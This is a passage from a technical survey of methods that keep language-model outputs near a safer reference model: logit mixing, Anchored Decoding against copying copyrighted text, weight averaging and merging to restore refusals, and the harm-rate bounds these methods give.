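The two larger models improved on both benchmarks, while the smaller ones mostly got worse. The AlpacaEval results at w = −1 for the two smaller models are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.

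Giving the trained policy more weight can raise the score on one benchmark while lowering others. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) put the reference and trained policies in one network by adding a layer at the bottom and training only that layer. They then took a weighted average of the logits computed with and without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the trained policy's weight from 1 to 2 increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.7% to 31.0%. But the score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72.7% to 65.5%. With the added layer switched off, mathematics accuracy was 82.2%.

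Larger weights degrade the text. Liu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding any claims. In their example, it did this well at a weight of 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

### When the reference is the less safe model

In that rewriting task, the reference was the model that invented claims, so moving toward it made the problem worse. Moving toward the reference also made the response worse in the earlier example of a chat model asked about fake credit cards, because that reference had not yet gone through preference training. With five-sixths of the weight on the reference, the mixture's response included a statement that it did not condone crime, but then offered a general overview of how to commit it.

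This ordering is probably common, because developers often teach refusals during preference training. Raising w in such models weakens the safeguards along with everything else that preference training added. Mixing in the reference makes a model safer only if the reference is the safer model for the harm in question.

### Near access-freeness

Anchored Decoding addresses the word-for-word copying of copyrighted text, a harm for which developers can choose a suitable reference. Its guarantee uses near access-freeness, a criterion that *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) based on copyright law. In the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the plaintiff's work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. A model trained without a work had no access to it, so any resemblance in its output is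 a coincidence.

The definition assigns to each protected work C a safe model μ_C, trained without C. A policy q is K-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, the divergence of q from μ_C is at most K. The developer chooses the measure of divergence. With max-divergence, the largest log ratio over all responses, the definition implies that

q(E) ≤ exp(K) · μ_C(E)

for any event E, such as producing a close copy of C. If the safe model would almost never produce a copy by accident, q rarely will either, provided K is small enough. KL divergence limits only the average log ratio, so Vyas and colleagues need an additional assumption to get a similar bound, namely that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average.

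The criterion applies to outputs, so a model may store a work in its parameters as long as it doesn't reproduce it. It also allows a model to repeat text that the user has pasted into the prompt, since the safe model would do the same. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) identifies a more serious gap by proving that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The criterion protects against copying from a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but gives no guarantee for multiple prompts, or for one prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not cover.

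### Choosing the weight from a budget

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) use one safe model, μ, for all protected works. It was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The other model, π, which they call risky, is stronger but may have memorized copyrighted books. Neither model needs further training.

At each token, the program looks for the distribution p that solves this problem:

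minimize KL(p‖π), subject to KL(p‖μ) ≤ b,

where b is the budget for that token. The aim is to stay as close as possible to the stronger model without moving more than b from the safe one.

The standard way to handle such a limit is to replace it with a penalty. The program minimizes KL(p‖π) + c · KL(p‖μ), where c is high enough to keep p within the limit. Dividing by 1+c gives the weighted sum of distances that defines the geometric mixture, with w = c/(1+c), so c = 1 gives w = 0.5. The solution is therefore the same kind of mixture that DeRa uses, but w now depends on how much the models' predictions for the token differ.

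Finding w is easy because the mixture's divergence from μ falls steadily as w rises. The program first checks whether the budget is zero, in which case it uses the safe model alone. If KL(π‖μ) is within the budget, it uses the risky model unchanged. Otherwise, exactly one value of w makes the divergence equal the budget. The program finds it with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. If a guess lands outside the interval known to contain w, the program halves that interval instead.

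In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, KL(π‖μ) is 1.00. With a fixed weight of 0.5, "maybe" has a probability of 30.7% and the mixture's divergence from μ is 0.19. If the budget is 0.5, some of it is unused, so the program tries a lower w. At w = 0.25 the divergence is 0.52, slightly too much. At w = 0.263 it is 0.50, and "maybe" has a probability of 47.4%.

The difference between the two rules becomes clear when the risky model's logit for "maybe" changes.

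| Logit of "maybe" under π | Probability under π | Fixed w = 0.5: probability | Fixed w = 0.5: KL from μ | Budget 0.5: w | Budget 0.5: probability | Budget 0.5: KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 14.0% | 0.01 | 0 | 21.2% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 66.5% | 30.7% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 47.4% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99.95% | 93.6% | 2.02 | 0.78 | 47.4% | 0.50 |

In the first row, the two models' predictions are nearly the same. The fixed weight still changes the risky model's output, while the budget rule does not. The last row resembles a memorized passage, where the risky model assigns a probability near 1 to a token that is unlikely under the safe model. With the fixed weight, the token is still generated 93.6% of the time. The budget rule raises w to 0.78, which limits the probability to 47.4%.

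He and colleagues also derived a version using max-divergence, whose solution is not a geometric mixture. It scales up the risky model's probabilities but caps each at exp(b) times the safe model's. With b = 0.5, "maybe" could have a probability of at most 14.8% in the last two rows. In their tests, this stricter version produced more fluent text for a given reduction in copying, but the text was less factually accurate.

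### From token budgets to a cap on the response

The token budgets add up to a limit on the whole response because of the chain rule for KL divergence. Let q be the policy that the program samples from, and h the text before token y_t. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum:

log(q(y)/μ(y)) = Σ log(q(y_t|h)/μ(y_t|h)), summed over the tokens.

Averaging the left-hand side over responses drawn from q gives KL(q‖μ). Averaging each term on the right over the possible next tokens gives the KL divergence at that step. So the divergence of the whole response is the sum of the token divergences, averaged over responses from q. If each token's divergence is within its budget, the total can't exceed the sum of the budgets. For example, a limit of 1.5 per token caps the divergence of a 200-token response at 300.

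The proof applies to the token-by-token policy that generates the text, so it avoids the gap between token-level and sequence-level mixtures. In the earlier example of a dangerous question, a fixed w = 0.5 at each token raised the divergence from the reference from 1.06 to 1.31. A budget of 0.25 per token would have capped it at 0.5, because that response involved only two choices. However, the resulting policy may not be the closest one to π under the same overall cap.

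Equal budgets are wasteful, since the models agree about most of the tokens in ordinary text. He and colleagues therefore let the program save what it doesn't use, which they call banking. If k is the allowance per token, the budget for token number t is

b_t = max(0, t · k − divergence used so far − D),

where D is a starting debt, explained below. Suppose k is 0.5 and D is zero. If the first token uses 0.07, the second has a budget of 0.93. If the second uses all of this, the third has 0.5. After any number of tokens t, the total used is at most t · k − D, or zero if that is negative, so a response of up to T tokens stays within K = k · T.

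The debt D keeps the output closer to the safe model when a prompt looks like the opening of a memorized text. For each token of the prompt, the program computes log(π/μ), the log of how many times more likely the token is under the risky model than under the safe one. It sets negative values to zero, and D is the average of the five largest values. With a debt of 3 and an allowance of 1.5, the first two tokens have no budget and come from the safe model alone.

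He et al. based these rules on how copying happens. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 180 excerpts from copyrighted books, 180 requests for biographies and 180 recent amateur stories that it could not have seen in training. Very large divergences from the safe model were most common after the book excerpts, and most copied passages began near the start of the model's continuation. Removing the debt or the banking worsened the trade-off between copying and quality. Letting the risky model write freely until the budget ran out also worsened it, because this leaves the early tokens unprotected.

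### How much copying it prevented

The main experiments paired each of two safe models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B, with each of three risky ones, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers trained TinyComma themselves so that it would share a vocabulary with Llama 3.1. The models in the other five pairs have different vocabularies, so the program converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, about one English letter, and mixes those.

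The models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. Six metrics compared each continuation with the real text:

- whether the overlap in individual words passed a threshold
- whether the overlap in word order passed a threshold
- the longest copied run in words
- the longest copied run in characters
- the total length of copied runs of at least six words
- the similarity of the two texts' three-word sequences

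For each metric, He and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the risky and safe models a method closed, then averaged the six results. A language model graded fluency from 1 to 5. To measure factual accuracy, they also had the models write biographies and used another program to check what share of the claims web search results supported.

The table applies this calculation to the average results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B.

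| Allowance per token (k) | Cap for 200 tokens (K) | Copying gap closed | Fluency | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 100% | 3.02 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99.9% | 3.52 | 24.1% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 99.6% | 3.86 | 48.3% |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 4.01 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 4.02 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 4.02 | 53.5% |
| 15 | 3,000 | 10% | 4.02 | 53.6% |
| Risky model alone | None | 0% | 4.04 | 52.0% |

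The table shows that smaller budgets closed much more of the gap than the "up to 75%" in He and colleagues' summary, which is the minimum reduction they required when comparing methods. At k = 3, the method removed most of the copying with almost no loss of quality. At k = 1.5, it removed nearly all of it, but fluency fell by 0.18 points and the share of supported claims fell by 3.7 percentage points. At k = 0.5, factual accuracy fell by more than half.

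Across the six pairs, the best settings that closed at least 75% of the gap lowered fluency by 0.02 to 0.10 points and left factual accuracy about the same or slightly higher. For TinyComma and Llama 3.1, the strongest competing method was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the smaller model. It reached a fluency of 3.77, with 44% of claims supported. Instructing the models not to reproduce copyrighted text barely reduced copying, and slightly increased it in Qwen.

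The evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1, whose longest copied run averaged more than 10 words, compared with fewer than 2 for the safe models. Qwen and Llama 4 averaged 3.0 and 2.4 words, so there was little copying to prevent. The detailed results for the two Llama 4 pairs are identical, which suggests one set is missing.

The formal cap explains only part of the protection. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of about 1 in 30. Reciting a token with certainty then uses log 30, or 3.4 units of the budget, so a cap of 300 would allow 88 tokens of verbatim text. But at k = 1.5, the longest copied run averaged only 1.7 words. This is probably because little of the budget is available at the start of a response, when most copying begins, and once the text has departed from the book, the risky model is less likely to return to it.

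A budget can also suppress knowledge that has nothing to do with copying. A large divergence may mean either that the risky model is reciting a book or that it knows an obscure fact. When He and colleagues raised k, accuracy recovered quickly in biographies of well-known people and more slowly in those of obscure people. On other tasks, the loss at k = 1.5 was modest. The mixture solved 48.8% of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama 3.1 and 1.8% for TinyComma.

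### Cost and untested uses

Running TinyComma alongside Llama 3.1 70B made generation only about 1.1 times slower, because TinyComma is about a fortieth of the size. DeRa adds more computation because its two models are normally the same size. Mixing by bytes made generation 1.5 times slower and, mainly because of the debt calculation, delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

He and colleagues suggest choosing other references to limit leaks of private information, enforce content policies or make generated code safer. Their safety tests covered only copying, including smaller experiments with news articles and characters from novels. They did not use the method to generate training data. It could serve as a regularized sampler whose divergence from the reference has a known cap, but the cap would apply to the samples, not to the model trained on them.

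Other harms may be harder to limit with a budget. Reciting a long passage produces a large divergence because nearly every token departs from what the safe model would write, but changing from a refusal to an answer can add very little. If the reference answers a dangerous question half the time, a policy that always answers, and otherwise writes exactly what the reference would, has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Even a cap of 100 for the whole response, the smallest nonzero one in the table, would allow that.

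## Averaging the weights of two models instead of their probabilities

DeRa and Anchored Decoding both run two models for every token. Weight interpolation avoids this by averaging the two models' parameters, also called weights, before anyone uses the result. If θ_π and θ_μ are the parameters of the current policy and the reference, the averaged model has the parameters

(1−w) · θ_π + w · θ_μ.

Weight averaging sets each parameter to the average of its values in the two models, so the models need the same architecture. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than either original, and standard software can serve it.

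The drawback is that no formula gives the averaged model's distribution in terms of the two original models' distributions. A program can compute the token-level geometric mixture from the two models' probabilities, but it has to run the averaged model to get that model's probabilities. The guarantees for geometric mixtures, such as a divergence from μ that falls steadily as w rises, hold for the averaged model only to the extent that it resembles a geometric mixture.

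### Why averaged parameters give roughly averaged logits

Let z be the logit of some token, and let s = 1−w be the fraction of the way from the reference to the current policy. For small changes in the parameters,

z(s) ≈ z(0) + s · g + s² · c/2.

Here g is the slope of the logit at the reference, in the direction that training moved the parameters, and c is its curvature in that direction. Setting s = 1 gives the current policy's logit, z(0) + g + c/2. Averaging the two models' logits therefore gives z(0) + s · g + s · c/2. Subtracting this from z(s) leaves

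−w(1−w) · c/2.

The slope has canceled, so the two methods agree when the models differ only slightly. The error grows with the square of the distance between the models, so if training moves the parameters twice as far in the same direction, the error is four times as large.

A tiny network whose logit is the product of two parameters shows both cases. Here w is 0.5, and the reference's parameters are both 1, so its logit is 1.

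| Parameters of π | Logit of π | Average of the logits | Logit from averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two models behave identically, but their average behaves differently. Large networks have a similar problem, because reordering the units within a layer changes the parameters without changing the output. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that averaging two separately trained networks therefore combines unrelated units and usually ruins the result. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly keep their units in the same places, and their parameters stay close together. The same is true when the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the current policy.

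Liu and colleagues tested how much performance the approximation loses. They combined Zephyr-7b with its reference by mixing probabilities and by averaging parameters, raising the trained model's mixing weight from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and GPT-4 graded the answers to 160 conversation questions. Averaging parameters worked, but with a "performance penalty", which they show in a plot without giving figures. They say this agrees with *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averaged policies trained on different rewards. *Rewarded soups* also found a few cases where averaging beat training directly on the combined reward, perhaps because averaging reduces random variation. The size of the penalty probably depends on the models and the task, and one conversation test is weak evidence about safety.

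### Running averages of past policies

Weight averaging can also combine a model with its own earlier versions. Munos and colleagues do this in Nash-EMA, an alternative to Nash-MD in which the opponent is a model whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. After each update, the average moves a small fraction of the way toward the current policy's parameters. If the expansion above holds, this opponent approximates a geometric mixture of all past policies, in which recent ones count most.

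This reduces the compute needed to run the opponent, but the starting policy's share of the average shrinks over time. If the average moves 1% of the way toward the current parameters at each update, the starting parameters make up 37% of it after 100 updates and 0.7% after 500. Nash-MD's convergence proof also does not cover Nash-EMA, because the proof relies on an exact mixture with the reference.

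### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used averaging at three points in RLHF. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Train two policies separately from the same starting model. Each has a KL penalty toward a moving average of its own parameters, which moves 1% of the way at each step.
2. Merge the two policies.
3. Average the merged model with the round's starting model, usually with w = 0.7 on the starting model, and begin the next round from the result.

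The second step uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the change from the starting model. Ramé and colleagues found that separate training runs changed the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. An ordinary average of two equally large perpendicular changes is only 71% as large as either, so it pulls the model back toward the start. Spherical interpolation gave higher rewards but slightly higher divergence.

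The third step can reduce KL divergence by a larger fraction than it reduces the reward gain. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in parameters. With w = 0.7, the model keeps 30% of the change but only about 9% of the divergence. The reward gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the change.

For larger changes, Ramé and colleagues argue that the divergence from the starting model is at most 1−w times its value before averaging. Their proof treats the averaged model as an arithmetic mixture, for which the bound holds. But averaging parameters approximates averaging logits, which produces a geometric mixture, and a geometric mixture can exceed the bound. Suppose μ gives each of two responses 50%, and π gives one of them 99.99%. The divergence of π from μ is 0.69, so the bound at w = 0.5 is 0.35. The geometric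 mixture still gives the favored response 99.0%, and its divergence is 0.64.

The experiments used Gemma 7B and a large reward model. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. With a penalty toward the fixed starting model, the reward leveled off at −0.62 for τ = 0.1 and at −0.46 for τ = 0.01. The moving anchor allowed higher rewards, but at low divergence the fixed anchor with τ = 0.01 did about as well. A developer who mainly wants to stay close to the reference may therefore gain little from a moving anchor.

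Later rounds helped up to a point. In side-by-side comparisons with the larger Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 0.5 meant "slightly better" and 1 meant "better". A policy trained with only the moving anchor averaged 0.07. The WARP policy averaged 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. After three rounds, it solved 66.8% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for the official Gemma 7B 1.1 release, though that release was trained differently. Ramé and colleagues did not report safety tests.

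WARP also doesn't keep the model near the original. The anchor moves with the policy, and each round pulls back only toward the previous round's result. If five rounds each moved the parameters equally far in the same direction and kept 30% of the change, the final model would be 1.5 times as far from the original as after a single round that kept all of its change. Ramé and colleagues do offer a final step that averages the result with the original model, which lets a developer choose a point closer to the original.

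Several 2026 methods also use moving or blended anchors. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model while pulling its parameters toward their own moving average, and *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving-average anchor in reinforcement learning more generally. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* introduces DAR, whose target interpolates between the current policy and the starting policy. On three datasets, DAR earned higher rewards at a given divergence than methods with a fixed anchor. However, the divergence reported for DAR blends the distances to the two policies, so the comparison doesn't establish that DAR stayed closer to the starting policy.

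### Merging toward a base model

Researchers also merge models after training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) tried to reduce overconfidence by averaging instruction-tuned models with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

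The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B, where w is the base model's weight. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Hu and colleagues use ToxiGen to measure safety around toxic language (higher is better) and WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge (lower is better).

| w | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
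| 1 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.7 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.1 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 0 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

An equal merge halved the calibration error and was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, but it followed instructions much less reliably. Giving the base model only 10% of the weight lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points, while the score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, dropped by less than one. Qwen2.5-7B lost even more of its ToxiGen advantage at that weight, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3.

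Averaging logits would probably not have caused such a sudden drop. If the instruct model is 90% confident in a yes-or-no answer, its logits for the two answers differ by 2.2. At w = 0.1, the base model could reverse that answer only if its own logits differed by more than 19.8 in the other direction, meaning it was almost certain of the opposite answer. So either averaging parameters behaved very differently from averaging logits, the instruct models were unsure about many ToxiGen answers, or the tests differed in some other way, such as the prompt format.

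It is also unclear what the score measures. Hu and colleagues call ToxiGen a test of generative toxicity, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a software package in which the ToxiGen task is to judge whether a statement is hateful. If they used that task, a lower score means that the model is worse at recognizing hate speech, not that it produces more of it. The nearly constant 43.2 could then come from a model that gives the same answer every time.

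### Merging to restore refusals

Averaging a model's weights with those of a safer model can also make it safer. Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. They tested three models on four tasks, with three training runs for each. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI's 330 harmful requests that led to a harmful response, as judged by a safety classifier. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.2% for Llama-3-8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

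| Fine-tuning task | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, merged | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Merging lowered Llama's harmful rate on every task, and its task scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains for Qwen were smaller. After medical fine-tuning, Llama's harmful rate was 24.3% with spherical interpolation and 4.1% with ordinary averaging. Farn and colleagues chose each method's mixing weight by task performance, without checking safety, which may explain part of this difference. They tested only direct requests, so the results don't show whether merged models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

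Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, averaged only the layers that seemed to have become less safe. They used the difference between the chat model's parameters and the base model's as a rough guide to what safety training had changed. If a layer's fine-tuning update pointed too far away from those changes, they averaged that layer with the matching layer of a separate model trained on safe responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses on another test, DirectHarm, after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. The whole-model merge, a rival method, combines the fine-tuned model with the original chat model.

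| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE also kept more of what the models had learned. Qwen-2.5's mathematics accuracy was 77.0% after fine-tuning, 65.7% after the whole-model merge and 78.4% with SafeMERGE. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing layers, because SafeMERGE also used a parent with extra safety training. That extra training probably explains why three of the four models became safer than the originals.

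Djuhera and colleagues also tested selecting layers by the size of their changes instead of the direction. Llama-3.1's harmful rate was then 17.4% and its mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% when they selected by direction. How far parameters have moved from a reference therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model has lost safety.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) identifies the direction in the original model's internal vectors that is associated with refusing. It then writes that direction into the fine-tuned model's parameters instead of averaging the two models.

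### Whether a merge can be less safe than both parents

Hu and colleagues claim that averaging an instruct model with its base can never produce a model less safe than the base, but their own results contradict this on the measures they chose. All nine Qwen merges scored lower on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3) than the base model (60.3). On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent.

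These gaps are at most 2.6 points, and the nine results are far from independent because merges with similar weights are nearly the same model. Still, the WMDP result has a plausible cause. The Gemma merges also beat both parents on general knowledge for most values of w, and a model that answers more questions correctly will probably answer more hazardous ones correctly too.

The refusal experiments contain other cases where the merged model was less safe than both parents, but the differences are small. Qwen's merged tool-use model gave harmful responses to 9.4% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 9.1% and 8.1% for its parents, or about one request more than the worse parent. In Djuhera and colleagues' results for Qwen-2 after fine-tuning on medical questions, the whole-model merge gave harmful responses 14.5% of the time on the same benchmark, compared with 11.5% for the original model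 and 13.2% for the fine-tuned one. Differences this small could be chance, so they are weak evidence that merging has this effect in practice.

The mathematics does not rule this out, however. Song and Zheng bound how much higher the training loss of an equal merge can be than the average loss of its parents. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the parents, so it allows a merge to be worse than both. Training loss is also an average over the data, so it can stay low while behavior on a few dangerous prompts changes. Even a merge that perfectly matched the averaged logits could be more harmful than both parents. In the earlier example of a dangerous question, the token-level mixture gave harmful answers 19% of the time, compared with 10% and 0.05% for the two policies it combined.

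Hu and colleagues also argue, more narrowly, that a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public. But a base model that follows instructions poorly may also be little help with a harmful request. The equal Gemma merge had the base model's ToxiGen score and more than twice its IFEval score. If its refusals also fell to the base model's level, which Hu and colleagues did not test, it could be more useful to a malicious user. The added risk may still be small, because such a user could fine-tune the public model directly. For a developer replacing a chat model with a merge, the relevant comparison is with the chat model, and merging lowered its ToxiGen scores by more than 20 points at every weight tested.

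## What closeness to the reference guarantees about harmful outputs

The argument that a mixture is safe because it is close to a safe reference holds only for some measures of closeness. If the reference rarely produces a harmful response, a small max-divergence guarantees that the mixture rarely does either, but only for harms that occur within a single response. A small KL divergence or a large weight on the reference doesn't guarantee that harmful responses stay rare.

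### A bound from the two policies' harm rates

Let A be the set of harmful responses to a prompt, and let π(A) and μ(A) be the total probabilities that the two policies give to it. Define

Z_A = Σ (π(y)/π(A))^(1−w) · (μ(y)/μ(A))^w, summed over the responses in A.

Like Z, this measures agreement, but only about which harmful responses are likelier than others. It is 1 if both policies divide their harmful probability in the same proportions and smaller otherwise. Adding up the mixture's probabilities over A gives

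m(A) = π(A)^(1−w) · μ(A)^w · Z_A / Z.

Since Z_A is at most 1,

m(A) ≤ π(A)^(1−w) · μ(A)^w / Z.

Suppose π gives a harmful response 1% of the time, μ gives one 0.01% of the time, and w is 0.5. The numerator of the bound is then 0.1%. If Z is 0.9, the mixture's harm rate is at most about 0.11%. If Z is 0.1, the bound is 1%, the same as π's own rate. If Z is 0.001, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

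Z can't be small when the policies are close, because it is at least exp(−w · KL(π‖μ)). With a divergence of 0.1 and w = 0.5, Z is at least 0.95, so dividing by it raises the bound by at most about 5%. The bound can grow much more over a long response. If Z_t is 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, dividing by all 500 values multiplies the bound by about 150.

### A mixture more harmful than both policies

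Dividing by Z can make the mixture more harmful than either policy. Suppose a dangerous prompt has three possible responses: two differently worded refusals and one harmful answer. The reference prefers the first refusal, the current policy prefers the second, and each gives the harmful answer 10% of the time. The geometric average leaves the harmful answer at 10% but lowers the combined probability of the refusals, so dividing by Z to make the probabilities sum to 1 raises the harmful answer above 10%.

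| w | First refusal | Second refusal | Harmful answer | KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (π) | 1% | 89% | 10% | 3.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 83.1% | 14.6% | 3.64 |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 68.9% | 23.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 32.7% | 32.7% | 34.6% | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 68.9% | 7.3% | 23.8% | 0.18 |
| 1 (μ) | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0 |

At w = 0.5, each refusal has a numerator of √(0.89 × 0.01), or 0.094, while the harmful answer's numerator is still 0.10. Z is 0.289, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.10/0.289, or 34.6%. As w rises from 0 to 0.5, the mixture moves steadily closer to the reference, but its harm rate more than triples.

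This happens because the policies agree about the harmful answer but disagree about how to refuse. In general, the mixture can be more harmful than both policies only if they agree more closely within the harmful responses than within the harmless ones. This can happen even when the refusals differ only in wording. Token-level mixing gives the same numbers if the three responses begin with different tokens and the policies agree on how each continues.

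An arithmetic mixture would give the harmful answer exactly 10% of the time, and its harm rate can never exceed that of the worse policy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which studies how to combine experts' forecasts, calls the underlying property eventwise independence, meaning that the combined probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give it. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) cites proofs from the early 1980s that only arithmetic averaging has this property, always produces valid probabilities and leaves identical forecasts unchanged. Any other formula for blending policies must therefore give up one of the other two properties to avoid the problem entirely.

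The same renormalization is useful when the two policies have different faults. Vyas and colleagues consider two models that have each memorized a different copyrighted text. Each model outputs its memorized text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution they share. The geometric mixture at w = 0.5 never outputs either text, because each text has zero probability under the other model. But Z is 0.5, and dividing by it makes everything in the shared distribution twice as likely as under either model. If 2% of that distribution were harmful, each model would produce harmful outputs 1% of the time and the mixture would produce them 2% of the time.

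Mixing therefore helps most against faults that only one policy has. When the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the current policy, the two probably share many faults. Early in training, they probably also word their refusals similarly, which keeps Z high and limits how much the mixture amplifies shared harms. How often real mixtures amplify these harms is unknown.

### KL divergence and rare events

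A developer could instead rely on a cap on the mixture's KL divergence from μ. Suppose an event has probability p under μ and x under another policy whose divergence from μ is at most K. Sorting all responses into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, can't raise the divergence, so

x · log(x/p) + (1−x) · log((1−x)/(1−p)) ≤ K.

The largest x that satisfies this is the highest probability the cap allows. For max-divergence, it is exp(K) · p. The table compares the two for an event with a probability of one in a million under μ. Budgets are in nats (natural-log units).

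| Budget | Highest probability, KL | Highest probability, max-divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 26% | 20 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

With a KL budget of one nat, the event can become about 95,000 times as likely. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use its whole budget on a few responses and stay almost identical to the reference elsewhere. Here the log ratio is about 11.5 for responses in the event and −0.1 for all others, which averages to 1 under the policy. Making the event rarer under μ reduces the risk only slightly. If its probability under μ were one in a billion, the same budget would still let the policy give it a probability of 5.9%.

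KL-penalized training would produce this worst case if the judge overrated only the harmful responses. The optimal policy reweights responses by exp(r/τ), which raises an event's probability as much as a given KL budget allows. A reward of about 11.6τ would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 9.5%.

The extra assumption that Vyas and colleagues use for KL divergence is that the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then, in nats, the event's probability is at most

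exp((1+ε) · K) · p + δ.

The final term, δ, matters most because the bound can't be smaller than it. If the log ratio strays from its average in 1% of responses, the bound is at least 1%, however rare the event is under the reference.

A fixed mixing weight doesn't cap max-divergence either. If M is the max-divergence of π from μ, the mixture's is (1−w) · M + log(1/Z). This never exceeds M, but it can still be large. If training has made some response a million times more likely than it is under the reference, the mixture at w = 0.5 makes it at least 1,000 times more likely than the reference does.

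A developer can cap divergence from the reference policy μ by rejecting responses. In a rule that Vyas and colleagues call CP-k, the program samples a complete response y from the current policy π and accepts it only if log(π(y)/μ(y)) is at most a chosen threshold. Otherwise it samples again. The distribution of accepted responses has a max-divergence from μ of at most the threshold plus log(1/a), where a is the share of sampled responses that are accepted.

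In the earlier example, the log ratios are −2.2 for the plain response, 1.6 for the better one and 6.0 for the harmful one. A threshold of 2 rejects only the harmful response, so 83% of the accepted responses are the better one, compared with 41% in the geometric mixture at w = 0.5. Like that mixture, the rule suppresses good responses that are rare under μ. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* describes an attack, VA3, that reliably extracted copies of chosen works from a modified version of CP-k.

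### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simpler rule with the stricter kind of bound. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected reward, keeps the top fraction f of the probability, and picks at random from those actions. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. At f = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As f approaches zero, it picks the highest-reward action that the base distribution can produce.

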